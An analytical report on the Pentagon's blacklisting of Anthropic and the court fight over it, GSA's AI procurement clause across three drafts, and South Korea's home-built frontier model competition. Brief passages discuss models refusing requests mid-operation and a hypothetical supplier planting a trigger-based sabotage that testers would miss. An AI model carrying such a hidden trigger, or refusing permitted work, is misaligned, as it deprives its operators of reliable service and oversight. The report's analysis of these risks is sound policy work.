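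The majority cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, to excuse the department from giving Anthropic constitutional due process before it acted. It also rejected the speech claim. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, because the department had acted over a refused contract term. This contradicts Lin's finding and is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which lists the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk.

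### Does an open restriction create the same risk as sabotage?

Anthropic's contractual restrictions might have made commanders hesitate, but they couldn't have stopped Claude in the middle of an operation. If an officer had used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose, the company wouldn't have seen the request and couldn't have switched the model off. At most, it could have brought a legal claim if it found out later.

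A refusal that comes from training can make a system fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. On this point the majority is right that motive doesn't determine the danger, because a crew that needs an answer in seconds is no better off if the developer meant well.

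But the supplier's motive affects how well a buyer can detect the danger. Suppose a model refuses one in 50 requests of a certain kind. If testers send it 200 such requests, they have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal. A saboteur could make the model fail only when it reads a particular place name or date, which testers might never try. Ordinary testing can therefore find many unwanted refusals, especially if the supplier has disclosed its limits and the testers know where to look, but it gives much less protection against a supplier that is trying to hide something.

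OpenAI, like Anthropic, trains its models to refuse some requests. If this is enough to make a developer a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude any of the leading developers whenever it chose.

The decision to exclude Anthropic alone therefore depends on a prediction that a company that openly objects to some uses of its software might secretly sabotage them later. The government can argue that a supplier with strong moral views about war has more reason to interfere than one without them, and that a wrong guess could lead to deaths. But the evidence for the prediction is thin. The government audited Anthropic's existing software and reported no malicious changes. A company planning sabotage would also have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet than to risk a $200 million agreement by arguing in public.

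Distrust is a good enough reason for the government not to buy from a company. The government should have to show more than distrust to bar other companies from buying from it too, and the two courts disagreed about how much more.

### Ending the contract or buying elsewhere

The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. By September the department had replaced Claude for most of its classified work, so switching was possible, though the designation may have sped it up.

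Ending the agreement would not have stopped Claude from reaching the military inside other companies' products. The government argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing rules address it. Those rules generally bar contractors from signing a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a company that the government has suspended or debarred, meaning formally excluded from contracts.

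The government's argument still has some merit. That rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. Debarment also has its own procedure, which normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond.

As a narrower measure, the department could have amended the contracts for the most sensitive systems to list the models that contractors could use in them. This would have taken longer than a single exclusion order, but the department had given itself six months to remove Claude anyway. It could also have required more testing for refusals, or asked Anthropic to accept a clause against unapproved changes, as the White House's June memorandum later allowed.

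The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had shown no milder measure was reasonably available. Its majority was understandably reluctant to second-guess a defence secretary in wartime. But the six-month replacement period also left time to give Anthropic notice and consider its reply, and the department kept using Claude while replacing it.

### What contractors have to do

The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Mondaq, the standard FASCSA contract clause bars a contractor from supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A company couldn't use Claude to write missile software under such a contract, but its recruiters could probably still use Claude to draft job advertisements. The company would need to be able to document that separation. When it bids for work under the clause, it must also make a "reasonable inquiry"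 before stating that it won't use excluded products.

It isn't clear which contractors these duties already bind. To apply the exclusion broadly, the department must post a formal order in the government's contractor database, and Steptoe reported on 19 October that it hadn't done so. According to the account on Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review advises them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement anyway. This caution is sensible because the department had already asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. The department has also suggested that the ban covers some systems even when nobody is using them to perform a contract, which Steptoe thinks may exceed its legal power.

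This kind of uncertainty can drive away customers who aren't legally required to leave. Before Lin's first order in March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner stopped using Claude for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government argued that the company's growth in the spring showed it hadn't suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then.

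The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond AI. It asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or whether a cloud provider would be one if it threatened to cut off a customer that didn't pay. The logistics example is weak because the company wouldn't be manipulating any technology. The cloud provider is a better comparison because cutting off access would disrupt a computer system the government relies on, and the majority's reading doesn't require a hostile motive.

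The ruling also makes it riskier for other developers to refuse the Pentagon's terms. A developer that rejects a clause now has to consider whether the department, besides buying from someone else, will tell the developer's customers to stop using its models. Smaller companies that sell mainly to defence contractors would find that threat especially hard to resist.

### The request for a rehearing

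Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Constantin reports that Anthropic argued the majority had let the department act without any prior process and had overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the chances are better than usual because of the dissent, the conflict with the San Francisco ruling and the importance of the issues to government contractors.

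On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse review by the full court, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept because the majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to any company that sells the government software with built-in limits. The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026, so the section 4713 designation remains in force.

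## The General Services Administration's AI clause in three versions

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic from defence work, the General Services Administration (GSA) was drafting a contract clause for civilian agencies that would similarly require suppliers to allow any lawful use of their AI. GSA negotiates contracts that many other agencies order from, so one clause can apply to suppliers across the government. GSA published its first draft on 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received notice of the Pentagon's designations. Suppliers could object in writing twice before the clause became binding, and by September GSA had dropped or softened many of the terms they disliked.

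### From a two-week comment period to a binding clause

GSA first planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts whose terms it updates together in a periodic "refresh". As Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains, this route avoided the usual notice-and-comment procedure for federal regulations and gave suppliers only until 20 March to respond. GSA then postponed the clause to the following refresh and extended the deadline to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

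On 17 June GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register and invited comments until 3 August. It issued the final clause on 28 September as a "class deviation", which changes the agency's contracting rules for a category of purchases without a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October.

| Provision | Draft of 6 March | Revision of 17 June | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model will process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
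| Licence and refusals | Use for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies" | A narrower licence | A licence to use the model |
| Origin | US systems only, with no foreign components | Preference for US companies; incidental foreign components allowed; none controlled by adversary governments | Duty to maximise the use of US systems and to disclose changes made for foreign governments |
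| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful and neutral | A duty to ensure both | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Ownership | Government owns its data, the outputs and custom work | The same, but suppliers keep their own material "in its original form" | The same, but suppliers also keep modified versions of their material and general improvements |
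| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI system | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier, or signed attestations | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Precedence over suppliers' commercial terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Which contracts are covered

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term. It also covered AI that a contractor merely used in its work. An accounting firm that used a chatbot to draft a report for an agency might have had the same duties as the company selling the chatbot.

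In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, proposed sorting AI into three tiers. Under the proposal, the clause would cover only AI that makes decisions or directly produces what the government is buying. It would not apply to ordinary office tools or to AI that only helps a contractor's staff.

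In June GSA limited the clause to language models that process government data. It exempted models embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and models incidental to the purchase. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), or ACT, which represents small software companies, pointed out that ChatGPT might be common enough to be exempt, even though a specialised medical model from a small company would be covered.

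In August, the Coalition filed *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) under a slightly longer name, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. It objected that "processed by" a language model could include software that only cleans up a document before the model reads it. It also expected cautious contracting officers to insert the clause whenever they were unsure.

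The final clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of the system the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses the model only for internal work or if the model is incidental to a commercial product. The accounting firm would therefore normally be exempt. A records system with a button that summarises files is harder to classify, because officials could reasonably disagree about whether the button is a material feature.

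### The licence and the ban on refusals

The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose throughout the contract. Unlike a usual licence, it would also have forbidden the system to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But the same provision stated that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or change its weights.

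These two sentences are hard to reconcile. A model refuses some requests because of its training, which is stored in its weights, and others because of separate filters or its system prompt. Together, the sentences seem to have required suppliers to switch off filters and instructions that enforced the suppliers' own policies, but let them keep trained refusals.

The government had a reasonable motive for wanting such a term, as Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had shown. But GSA did not define "discretionary". If no law requires a company to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, the company's decision to block such explanations is arguably discretionary. The Coalition for Government Procurement warned that the government might be unable to buy any current commercial model with its safeguards in place, and asked GSA to exempt refusals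 made for legal, security or essential safety reasons.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA had pulled back from the sweeping licence in June. GSA seems to have dropped the ban on refusals too. The Coalition's August comments go through the June text provision by provision without mentioning the ban, which the Coalition had strongly opposed in the spring. Neither MeriTalk's account of the final clause nor Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions it. A supplier with limits like the two Anthropic defended at the Pentagon could therefore probably sign the civilian clause, although the exact wording of the licence would matter.

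### M-25-22 and "American AI"

The preference for American AI comes from M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on how agencies buy AI. It established a policy of maximising the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. Under that policy, an agency can still buy a foreign product if no American one meets its needs.

GSA's March draft cited M-25-22 for its definition of "American AI Systems" but turned the preference for such systems into a requirement. Contractors could use only American systems, and the draft banned any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled. The Professional Services Council, the trade association for government service contractors, objected in *PSC Urges Alignment with Commercial Practices in GSA's Draft AI Terms* (2026) that the draft was inconsistent with the Office of Management and Budget's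 AI guidance.

The draft also didn't define "developed and produced in the United States." The Coalition asked about a system whose staff were split between the United States and another country, and about an American company whose model was located abroad. It doubted that contractors could trace every component, since even American companies use open-source software and training data from around the world. It also argued that the European Union and other allies, which the administration was urging to relax their rules on keeping data within their borders, could cite GSA's clause as a reason to refuse.

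The Coalition suggested looking instead at who controls a model and where its weights are hosted and run. GSA moved in that direction in June. According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), contractors had to maximise their use of models developed, managed and operated by companies incorporated in the United States. They couldn't use components from entities directed or controlled by adversary governments. Incidental foreign components were acceptable if they introduced no security risk or foreign control and if the systems holding government data met federal security standards.

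Under the final clause, contractors must maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign government control. They must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. The duty to maximise is close to the policy in M-25-22, but it has no measure or threshold for compliance, so a contractor could claim to have complied after considering only one American alternative.

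One security problem GSA raised in June was that a foreign owner might covertly change a model while the contractor stayed the same. A test based on control deals better with this problem, but it is less useful against a fault hidden in a component before an American company downloaded it. The component's origin gives some indication of that risk, though American developers can hide faults too.

#### One product under the three versions

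Suppose a company in Ohio sells software to an agency. The software reads grant applications and drafts a summary of each. It uses an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. An American laboratory trained most of the model, but the part that reads scanned pages came from a French laboratory. The Ohio company runs its own copy in a US data centre that the government has approved.

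The March draft would have excluded this product because a French laboratory had developed one of its AI components, even though no application ever left the United States. The company could have replaced the French component, but it would then have had to check the origin of everything else in the model. It would also have been responsible for the American laboratory's compliance with the clause, even if the two had never been in contact.

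Under the June draft, the French component would probably have been acceptable if the agency agreed that it was incidental. The draft's examples were open-source components and published research. The Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether open-weight models with foreign contributors qualified. An agency might also decide that the component isn't incidental, because the software needs it to read scanned applications.

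The Ohio company could then have passed the origin test and still failed the flow-down requirement. As the model's developer, the American laboratory belonged to one of the four groups of suppliers that had to accept terms from the clause or attest that they had implemented them. A laboratory that gives its model away has little reason to sign anything for one of its users.

The final clause removes most of that problem, because the laboratory never handles the grant applications. Contractors also don't have to pass the origin terms on to a "Fully Open Model" or an "Open-LLM Component", according to Mondaq. A model whose developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data secret might not count as fully open. The exception covers only passing the terms on, so the Ohio company itself presumably still has to maximise its use of American systems. It would also have to disclose any changes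 the French laboratory had made to comply with foreign law, if it could find out about them.

If a Chinese company had made the scanning part, the March draft would have excluded the product for the same reason as before. Under the June version, exclusion would have depended on whether the Chinese government directed or controlled that company. Under the final clause, the Ohio company could argue that it runs the part on its own servers, so nobody in China can order the data handed over. A cautious contracting officer might still reject the product because the part's maker could have hidden something in it.

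### Neutrality becomes an effort to be accurate

GSA took its neutrality terms from President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke" AI. Under the March version, contractors only had to make "commercial efforts" to comply, but the government could test a system at any time with benchmarks it didn't have to disclose. It could suspend a system that performed badly, and if it terminated a contract over neutrality, the contractor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

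The June text was stricter in that contractors now had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, but it was milder in other ways. GSA dropped "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of a dogma, required written notice before a supplier became liable for removal costs, and capped those costs at a percentage that the contracting officer would fill in. The agency also promised to disclose its test methods if it used them as grounds for termination.

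ACT objected that suppliers would see the methods only once the government was trying to end the contract. It accepted that publishing the exact tests would let companies build models just to pass them. Instead, it asked for a general description when the contract was signed, and for the government to be unable to change that description later. This would have been a sensible compromise, because a supplier would know in advance whether the agency planned to test its model with essays on party politics or questions about history.

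ACT's claim that virtually all models would break the rules is less convincing. ACT argued that every developer deliberately selects training data, and the June text listed data selection as one way to introduce bias. But the text prohibited only intentional partisan or ideological judgements, so choosing data for quality or cost wouldn't have broken it. ACT argued more convincingly that a company building on someone else's open-weight model can't know why the developer chose the data.

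In the final clause, GSA kept one duty, to "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA dropped the explicit demand for a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Memorandum M-26-04 still directs agencies to include the neutrality principles in their contracts for language models, so an agency buying through GSA may have to add them itself. Suppliers could then face a different neutrality term from each agency.

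### Who owns the data and the custom work

All three versions give the government ownership of the data it puts into a model and of work developed specifically for the government. They also prohibit suppliers from using government data to train models for other customers, though in the final version a contract can authorise this. The dispute was mainly about what else the government would own.

The March draft gave the government ownership of every output, including logs and metadata, and of any improvements derived from government data. The Coalition cited the example of a product that answers a question by quoting the supplier's technical manual. The government might have owned the quoted text because the answer was an output.

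In June, GSA added protection for a supplier's "Background Data", meaning its own content and reference material. But the government would still own any output, even output derived from that material. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called this circular, because a supplier's property could become the government's by passing through the model.

The final clause removes most of that circularity. Suppliers keep their existing products and know-how even if they improve them during the contract, and logs and metadata no longer count as outputs. They also keep "general capability gains" that don't contain or reveal government data. If the Ohio company found a faster way to read badly scanned pages, it could probably use the method for its other customers.

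The company would still lose custom work. If it trained a version of the model on the agency's past grant decisions, only the government could use that version, and the company would have to delete its weights and any backups at the end of the contract unless told otherwise. The Coalition had asked for the right to reuse custom work and for more time to clear backups, but Legal 500 doesn't mention either concession. The deletion rule is reasonable for weights trained on sensitive records, since a model can memorise parts of its training data, but it makes less sense for custom work that contains no government information.

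### Flow-down and precedence in practice

In March GSA made contractors responsible for the compliance of any company that "directly or indirectly" provided the AI system, though a contractor that resells a large developer's model has little power over the developer. The software association BSA later described this problem as an inability to "flow up" requirements to model developers.

The June version divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own terms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would apply to companies that might not be party to the main contract. A contractor could instead get a signed statement that a supplier had met the requirements, but the Coalition said that the large developers don't sign such statements for individual customers.

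The final clause applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, and only to the extent that they handle government data. To show they have vetted these subcontractors, contractors can use existing audit reports and certifications, including those from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. The text still refers to the four kinds of supplier from June without defining them, and according to Mondaq's analysis, it was unclear whether GSA would issue new terms for them.

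Contractors still depend on what developers tell them. Contractors must give 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. If a developer retires a model on short notice, the contractor has five business days to pass on the news and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor. This addresses a problem the Coalition raised in March, that contractors often don't know about a developer's updates in advance.

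GSA conceded much less on precedence. Government contracts for commercial products rank their documents to determine which one applies if two conflict. GSA placed its clause in the highest rank, above the supplier's own terms. If a supplier's standard terms allow it to train on customers' conversations and the clause forbids this, the clause applies.

That settles the matter between the agency and its contractor, but it doesn't change the contractor's agreement with the model's developer. If the developer insists on keeping data for 60 days and the agency requires immediate deletion, the contractor has to breach one agreement or find another model. The Coalition asked GSA to limit precedence to the security of government data and to excuse contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate. The final text defers to applicable law and other mandatory contract clauses, but it still overrides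 suppliers' commercial agreements.

The final clause contains fewer demands than the March draft, so it conflicts with fewer commercial terms. But if GSA later restores the broad licence, the precedence rule will already be in the contracts, and the licence would override any supplier's usage policy that conflicted with it.

### Which objections match the changes

| Request | Who made it | Final clause |
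|---|---|---|
| Cover only data sent directly to the model | Coalition | Adopted, and extended to data the model produces |
| Exempt contractors' internal use of AI | Coalition | Adopted |
| Judge origin by control and operation | Coalition | Largely adopted |
| Exempt open-model developers that don't host services from flow-down | ACT | Largely adopted |
| Replace "must be truthful" with reasonable efforts | Coalition | Adopted |
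| Base coverage on the amount and sensitivity of data | ACT | Not adopted |
| Limit precedence to data security | Coalition | Not adopted |
| Hold a formal rulemaking before using the clause | Coalition | Promised for later |

Some of the changes closely match the Coalition's requests. In March the Coalition asked GSA to limit incident reports to those "impacting AI systems used in performance of this contract". The final version covers incidents "affecting an LLM used in the performance of the contract" that may also affect government data. The Coalition had also complained that contractors would have to report every trivial breach of the clause within 72 hours, and GSA limited that duty to material violations the contractor actually knows about.

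The Professional Services Council claimed some of the credit for the changes. "GSA listened, and it shows," said the council's Jim Carroll in *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026). In its summary, *PSC Comments on GSA's Revised Draft GSAR Clause on LLM Data Safeguarding* (2026), the council welcomed the narrower licence, the protection of suppliers' intellectual property and the risk-based approach to foreign ownership. It still objected to some provisions, including flow-down terms for developers of open-weight models, and GSA then relaxed those terms as well.

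There is good evidence that the comments had some influence. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA attributed its June revisions to the comments it had received. GSA also asked in June whether its new wording on coverage addressed earlier concerns that the clause was too broad, so it changed that provision at least partly in response to them.

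Crediting a particular change to a particular group is much harder. Several associations made overlapping requests, and GSA may also have heard from agencies that wanted to keep buying popular products. The White House wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, which gave GSA its own reason to remove terms that might drive suppliers away. A return to the wording of M-25-22 could reflect ordinary legal caution. The neutrality terms are also a reason not to read too much into the matches between requests and changes. The Coalition asked GSA to delete them in March, but GSA made their central duty stricter in June.

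### What civil-society groups asked for

Four groups that work on civil liberties and democratic institutions objected to the March draft for other reasons in an April letter (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026). They thought the licence and the ban on refusals would make AI less safe by forcing suppliers to answer requests regardless of risk. They also warned that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, so a "lawful" purpose could still be harmful.

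The groups argued that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality, and that a rule can't be neutral if it names diversity as a disfavoured idea. EPIC and three allies objected to the neutrality terms again in August. In a related point, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) expressed fear that the government would end up with suppliers chosen for political compliance rather than technical skill, and that later administrations of either party would exploit the precedent.

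GSA narrowed the licence and removed the reference to diversity in June, then dropped the neutrality wording in September. These changes match what the four groups wanted, but they are weak evidence that the groups influenced GSA. Industry had also opposed the licence and the neutrality terms, and the White House had already removed the same example of diversity from M-26-04 in December 2025.

Human review would have been a better test of the groups' influence on safety. The March draft let suppliers' staff look at government data only when strictly necessary. The four groups feared that this would prevent routine safety checks and make it harder to notice when a system malfunctioned, and the Coalition also objected. In June GSA moved further from what the four groups and the Coalition had asked for, asking for automated processing "without human content review" during normal operations.

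### Is there a safety requirement in the clause?

The final clause requires contractors to protect government data, report security incidents promptly and provide "commercially reasonable means" for officials to oversee a model and intervene. A model that works through several steps must make a summary of the recorded steps available. MeriTalk notes that this doesn't include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An official could see that a model had searched a database and opened three files, but not necessarily why it had chosen those files.

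These measures can make a system safer, but they don't require a supplier to show before use that a model refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions. The closest rule covers changes to a model. The June version required suppliers to report within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails. Legal 500 reports that the final clause also has separate rules on safety and performance degradation.

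A duty to report a decline doesn't set a minimum. Suppose one model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and an update reduces that to 80 per cent. Under the June wording, the contractor would probably have to report the change. It would have nothing to report for a second model that had refused only 80 per cent from the start, even though the two models would now be equally safe.

GSA can reasonably argue that a general clause is the wrong place for such a test. A model that summarises grant applications doesn't need the same safeguards as one that can change an agency's computer systems, and agencies already have separate rules for high-impact uses. But those rules depend on each agency recognising the risk. GSA included detailed rules on data formats and deletion in the general clause, so it could also have required suppliers to provide the results of safety tests they had already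 run.

### First use and the promised rulemaking

Since 19 October GSA has had to include the clause in new solicitations that meet its conditions. Contracting officers can also add it to earlier solicitations and existing contracts. Schedule suppliers will receive it through refreshes and mass modifications, which change many contracts at once. This gives some of them more time to prepare but falls short of the phased timetable the Professional Services Council requested.

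The October accounts by MeriTalk and Legal 500 describe contractors' new duties but no dispute or penalty under the clause. Legal 500 advised contractors to check each order separately and, before signing, to plan for exporting and deleting data. Early problems are likely to involve the meaning of "material feature" and developers that won't give contractors the information they need.

GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another public comment period. Its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), had left open whether it would use a deviation, a rulemaking or both. GSA chose to start with the deviation, which put the clause into contracts before it had finished the process that the Coalition had wanted first. The rulemaking could still narrow the clause further or restore terms that GSA removed. It should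 also produce better evidence of who influenced the text, because agencies normally publish responses to the main comments with a final rule.

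## South Korea's requirement for a home-built frontier model

The General Services Administration asks suppliers to prefer American AI, but its clause provides no money to develop it. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has been funding a domestic model through a competition since June 2025. Each team must train its own model instead of adapting a foreign one. The model must also reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

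### How the competition works

Fifteen groups applied, and on 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put the government's total support at 200 billion won (about $150 million), including data and processors. The ministry planned to judge the teams every six months until only two remained in 2027, according to asiae.co.kr's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

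The ministry increased each team's computing support from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. An official estimated that renting the larger number for six months would cost 40 billion won per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

In the first round, each model could earn up to 40 points from benchmark tests, 35 from a committee of ten outside experts and 25 from 49 professional users of AI. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. It filled one of the vacant places with another start-up, Motif Technologies, but eliminated it in August.

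### 95 per cent of a moving score

The target is 95 per cent of the best foreign model's score, so it rises whenever that score does. Suppose the best score is 50 out of 100 when the project starts and 80 when it ends. The target then rises from 47.5 to 76, and a Korean team that just met it at the start would have to gain 28.5 points to meet it at the end. If the team made no progress, it would finish with 59 per cent of the best foreign score.

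If the leader in this example gained its 30 points evenly over two years, it would have gained 1.25 points a month and reached 76 about three months before the end. To meet the target, a team would therefore have to stay within about three months of the world's best model, which would be hard with 1,000 processors.

When scores are near the top of a test's range, expressing one as a percentage of another can make the gap look smaller than it is. If the leader scores 98 out of 100, a model that scores 93.1 meets the 95% target but makes more than three times as many mistakes.

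The target also depends on which foreign models count. *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, describes them as the most advanced released in the past six months. But in the first round, ten of the benchmark points came from comparing each team's model with a foreign model that the team had chosen as its target. LG and Upstage both received all ten. At the ministry's briefing, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that some teams had reached 100 per cent or more of their chosen models' performance, but that a gap remained with the top frontier models (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026, a translated transcript).

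For the second round, the ministry based 25 of the 40 benchmark points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that combines several tests. Motif's index score of 47 earned it 11.9 points, so each index point was apparently worth about a quarter of an evaluation point, regardless of the leading foreign model's score. None of the reported eliminations depended on whether a team had reached 95 per cent, so the figure has worked as a goal for the whole project rather than a requirement that a team could fail.

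A new version of the index has since made progress harder to follow. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 in August but 9 in early December, when the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. The later figures come from ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays reporting by the Korean outlet The Elec. The two versions of the index aren't directly comparable, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse. But it shows that a model's percentage of the leader's score can depend heavily on how hard the test is.

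### Naver's borrowed encoders

The ministry's original notice defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer does everything "from model design to pre-training", the first and largest stage of training. It contrasted this with fine-tuning a foreign model, which means training a finished model further. The definition excluded a lightly adapted foreign model, but it was less clear whether a largely new model with one borrowed part would qualify.

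Naver Cloud's model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, was of the second kind. It used a vision encoder from Qwen, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder turns images, video or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver disclosed in its technical report that it had used the weights of existing encoders unchanged. Naver's total score put it among the top four teams, DigitalToday reported, but the ministry eliminated it for failing the independence criteria. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, because its benchmark results were too low.

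When it announced the results, the ministry said teams could use open-source material but had to initialise the weights and then train them. Initialising means setting the weights to starting values, usually random ones, so they keep nothing from another developer's training.

| What a team reused | How the ministry treated it |
|---|---|
| Another model's weights, unchanged | Disqualified Naver's model |
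| An outside encoder, with its weights reset and retrained | Acceptable in principle |
| Open-source software | Encouraged, if the licence leaves the team free to modify and run its model |
| Ideas from another model's architecture | Wanted an original design, and found that the other teams had met this condition |
| Others' work without proper credit | An ethical shortcoming, not a reason for elimination |

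The last row refers to Upstage and SK Telecom, which experts had criticised for how they cited their sources.

The explanation still didn't cover a team that started from Alibaba's weights and trained them further, so that the weights were changed but never reset. Ryu promised to make the standard more specific, possibly by giving more points for more direct training. That would be a sensible way to handle partial reuse, but it also suggests that the first text was unclear. The ministry kept a minimum independence check in the second round. It also raised the related points from 10 to 15 after calls for stronger checks on both independence and usability, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

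Naver replied that it had its own encoders, that the borrowed part was a small share of the model, and that it could replace that part at any time. Ryu said Naver gave this explanation only after the evaluation had ended and had never asked about encoders beforehand. The ministry was entitled to apply its minimum condition, but a deadline for replacing the part would have tested Naver's claim and, if the claim was true, kept a strong team in the competition.

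Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to apply for the vacant place. Only Motif and Trillion Labs applied, according to DigitalToday's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications*.

### What training from scratch buys

The ministry's first argument is that teams build skills by doing the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience", as Ryu put it. A company that copies an encoder gets a working part but learns little about how to make a better one. This is a good reason to fund training that a company would otherwise skip to save money, although it applies less to Naver if Naver had already built encoders.

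The ministry also wants Korea to be able to improve and operate its models in any situation, without a foreign company changing the licence or interfering with their use. In DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that a team needs the right to modify and run a model, and with that right need not build every part from scratch. His argument is strong for weights that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence, because Alibaba can't switch off a file on Naver's servers. But Alibaba could stop publishing improved versions, and downloaded weights might contain a fault that is hard to find.

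Security of supply became a more pressing concern in 2026. At a parliamentary audit, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon admitted that the government had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and called frontier AI a strategic asset that the country must obtain (이 (2026), *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*). A home-built model would give Korea something to use if foreign companies refused to sell. But the origin rule secures only part of the supply, because the teams train on American processors. Upstage earned credit in the second round for working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, though the dependence on Nvidia remains.

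### What it costs

Critics think the rule makes teams spend time and computing power on parts that already exist. Cho Kyung-hyun, a computer scientist at New York University, called Naver's elimination "regrettable" and argued that AI's strength comes from combining different inputs into one system. Others told The Korea Herald (*Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule*) that few companies can afford to train large vision models from scratch. Some also suspected that the ministry would have been more lenient if the encoder had come from the United States. The rule doesn't distinguish between countries, and no other team had a comparable encoder from an American company, so the results don't show whether that suspicion is right.

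They also don't show how much the rule has reduced performance, because no team built the same model with and without it. Motif's score of 47 was the highest for a model from any country other than the United States and China, which suggests that a small company can train a competitive model under the rule. The score was well below the top of the scale, but Motif had far fewer resources than the leading developers.

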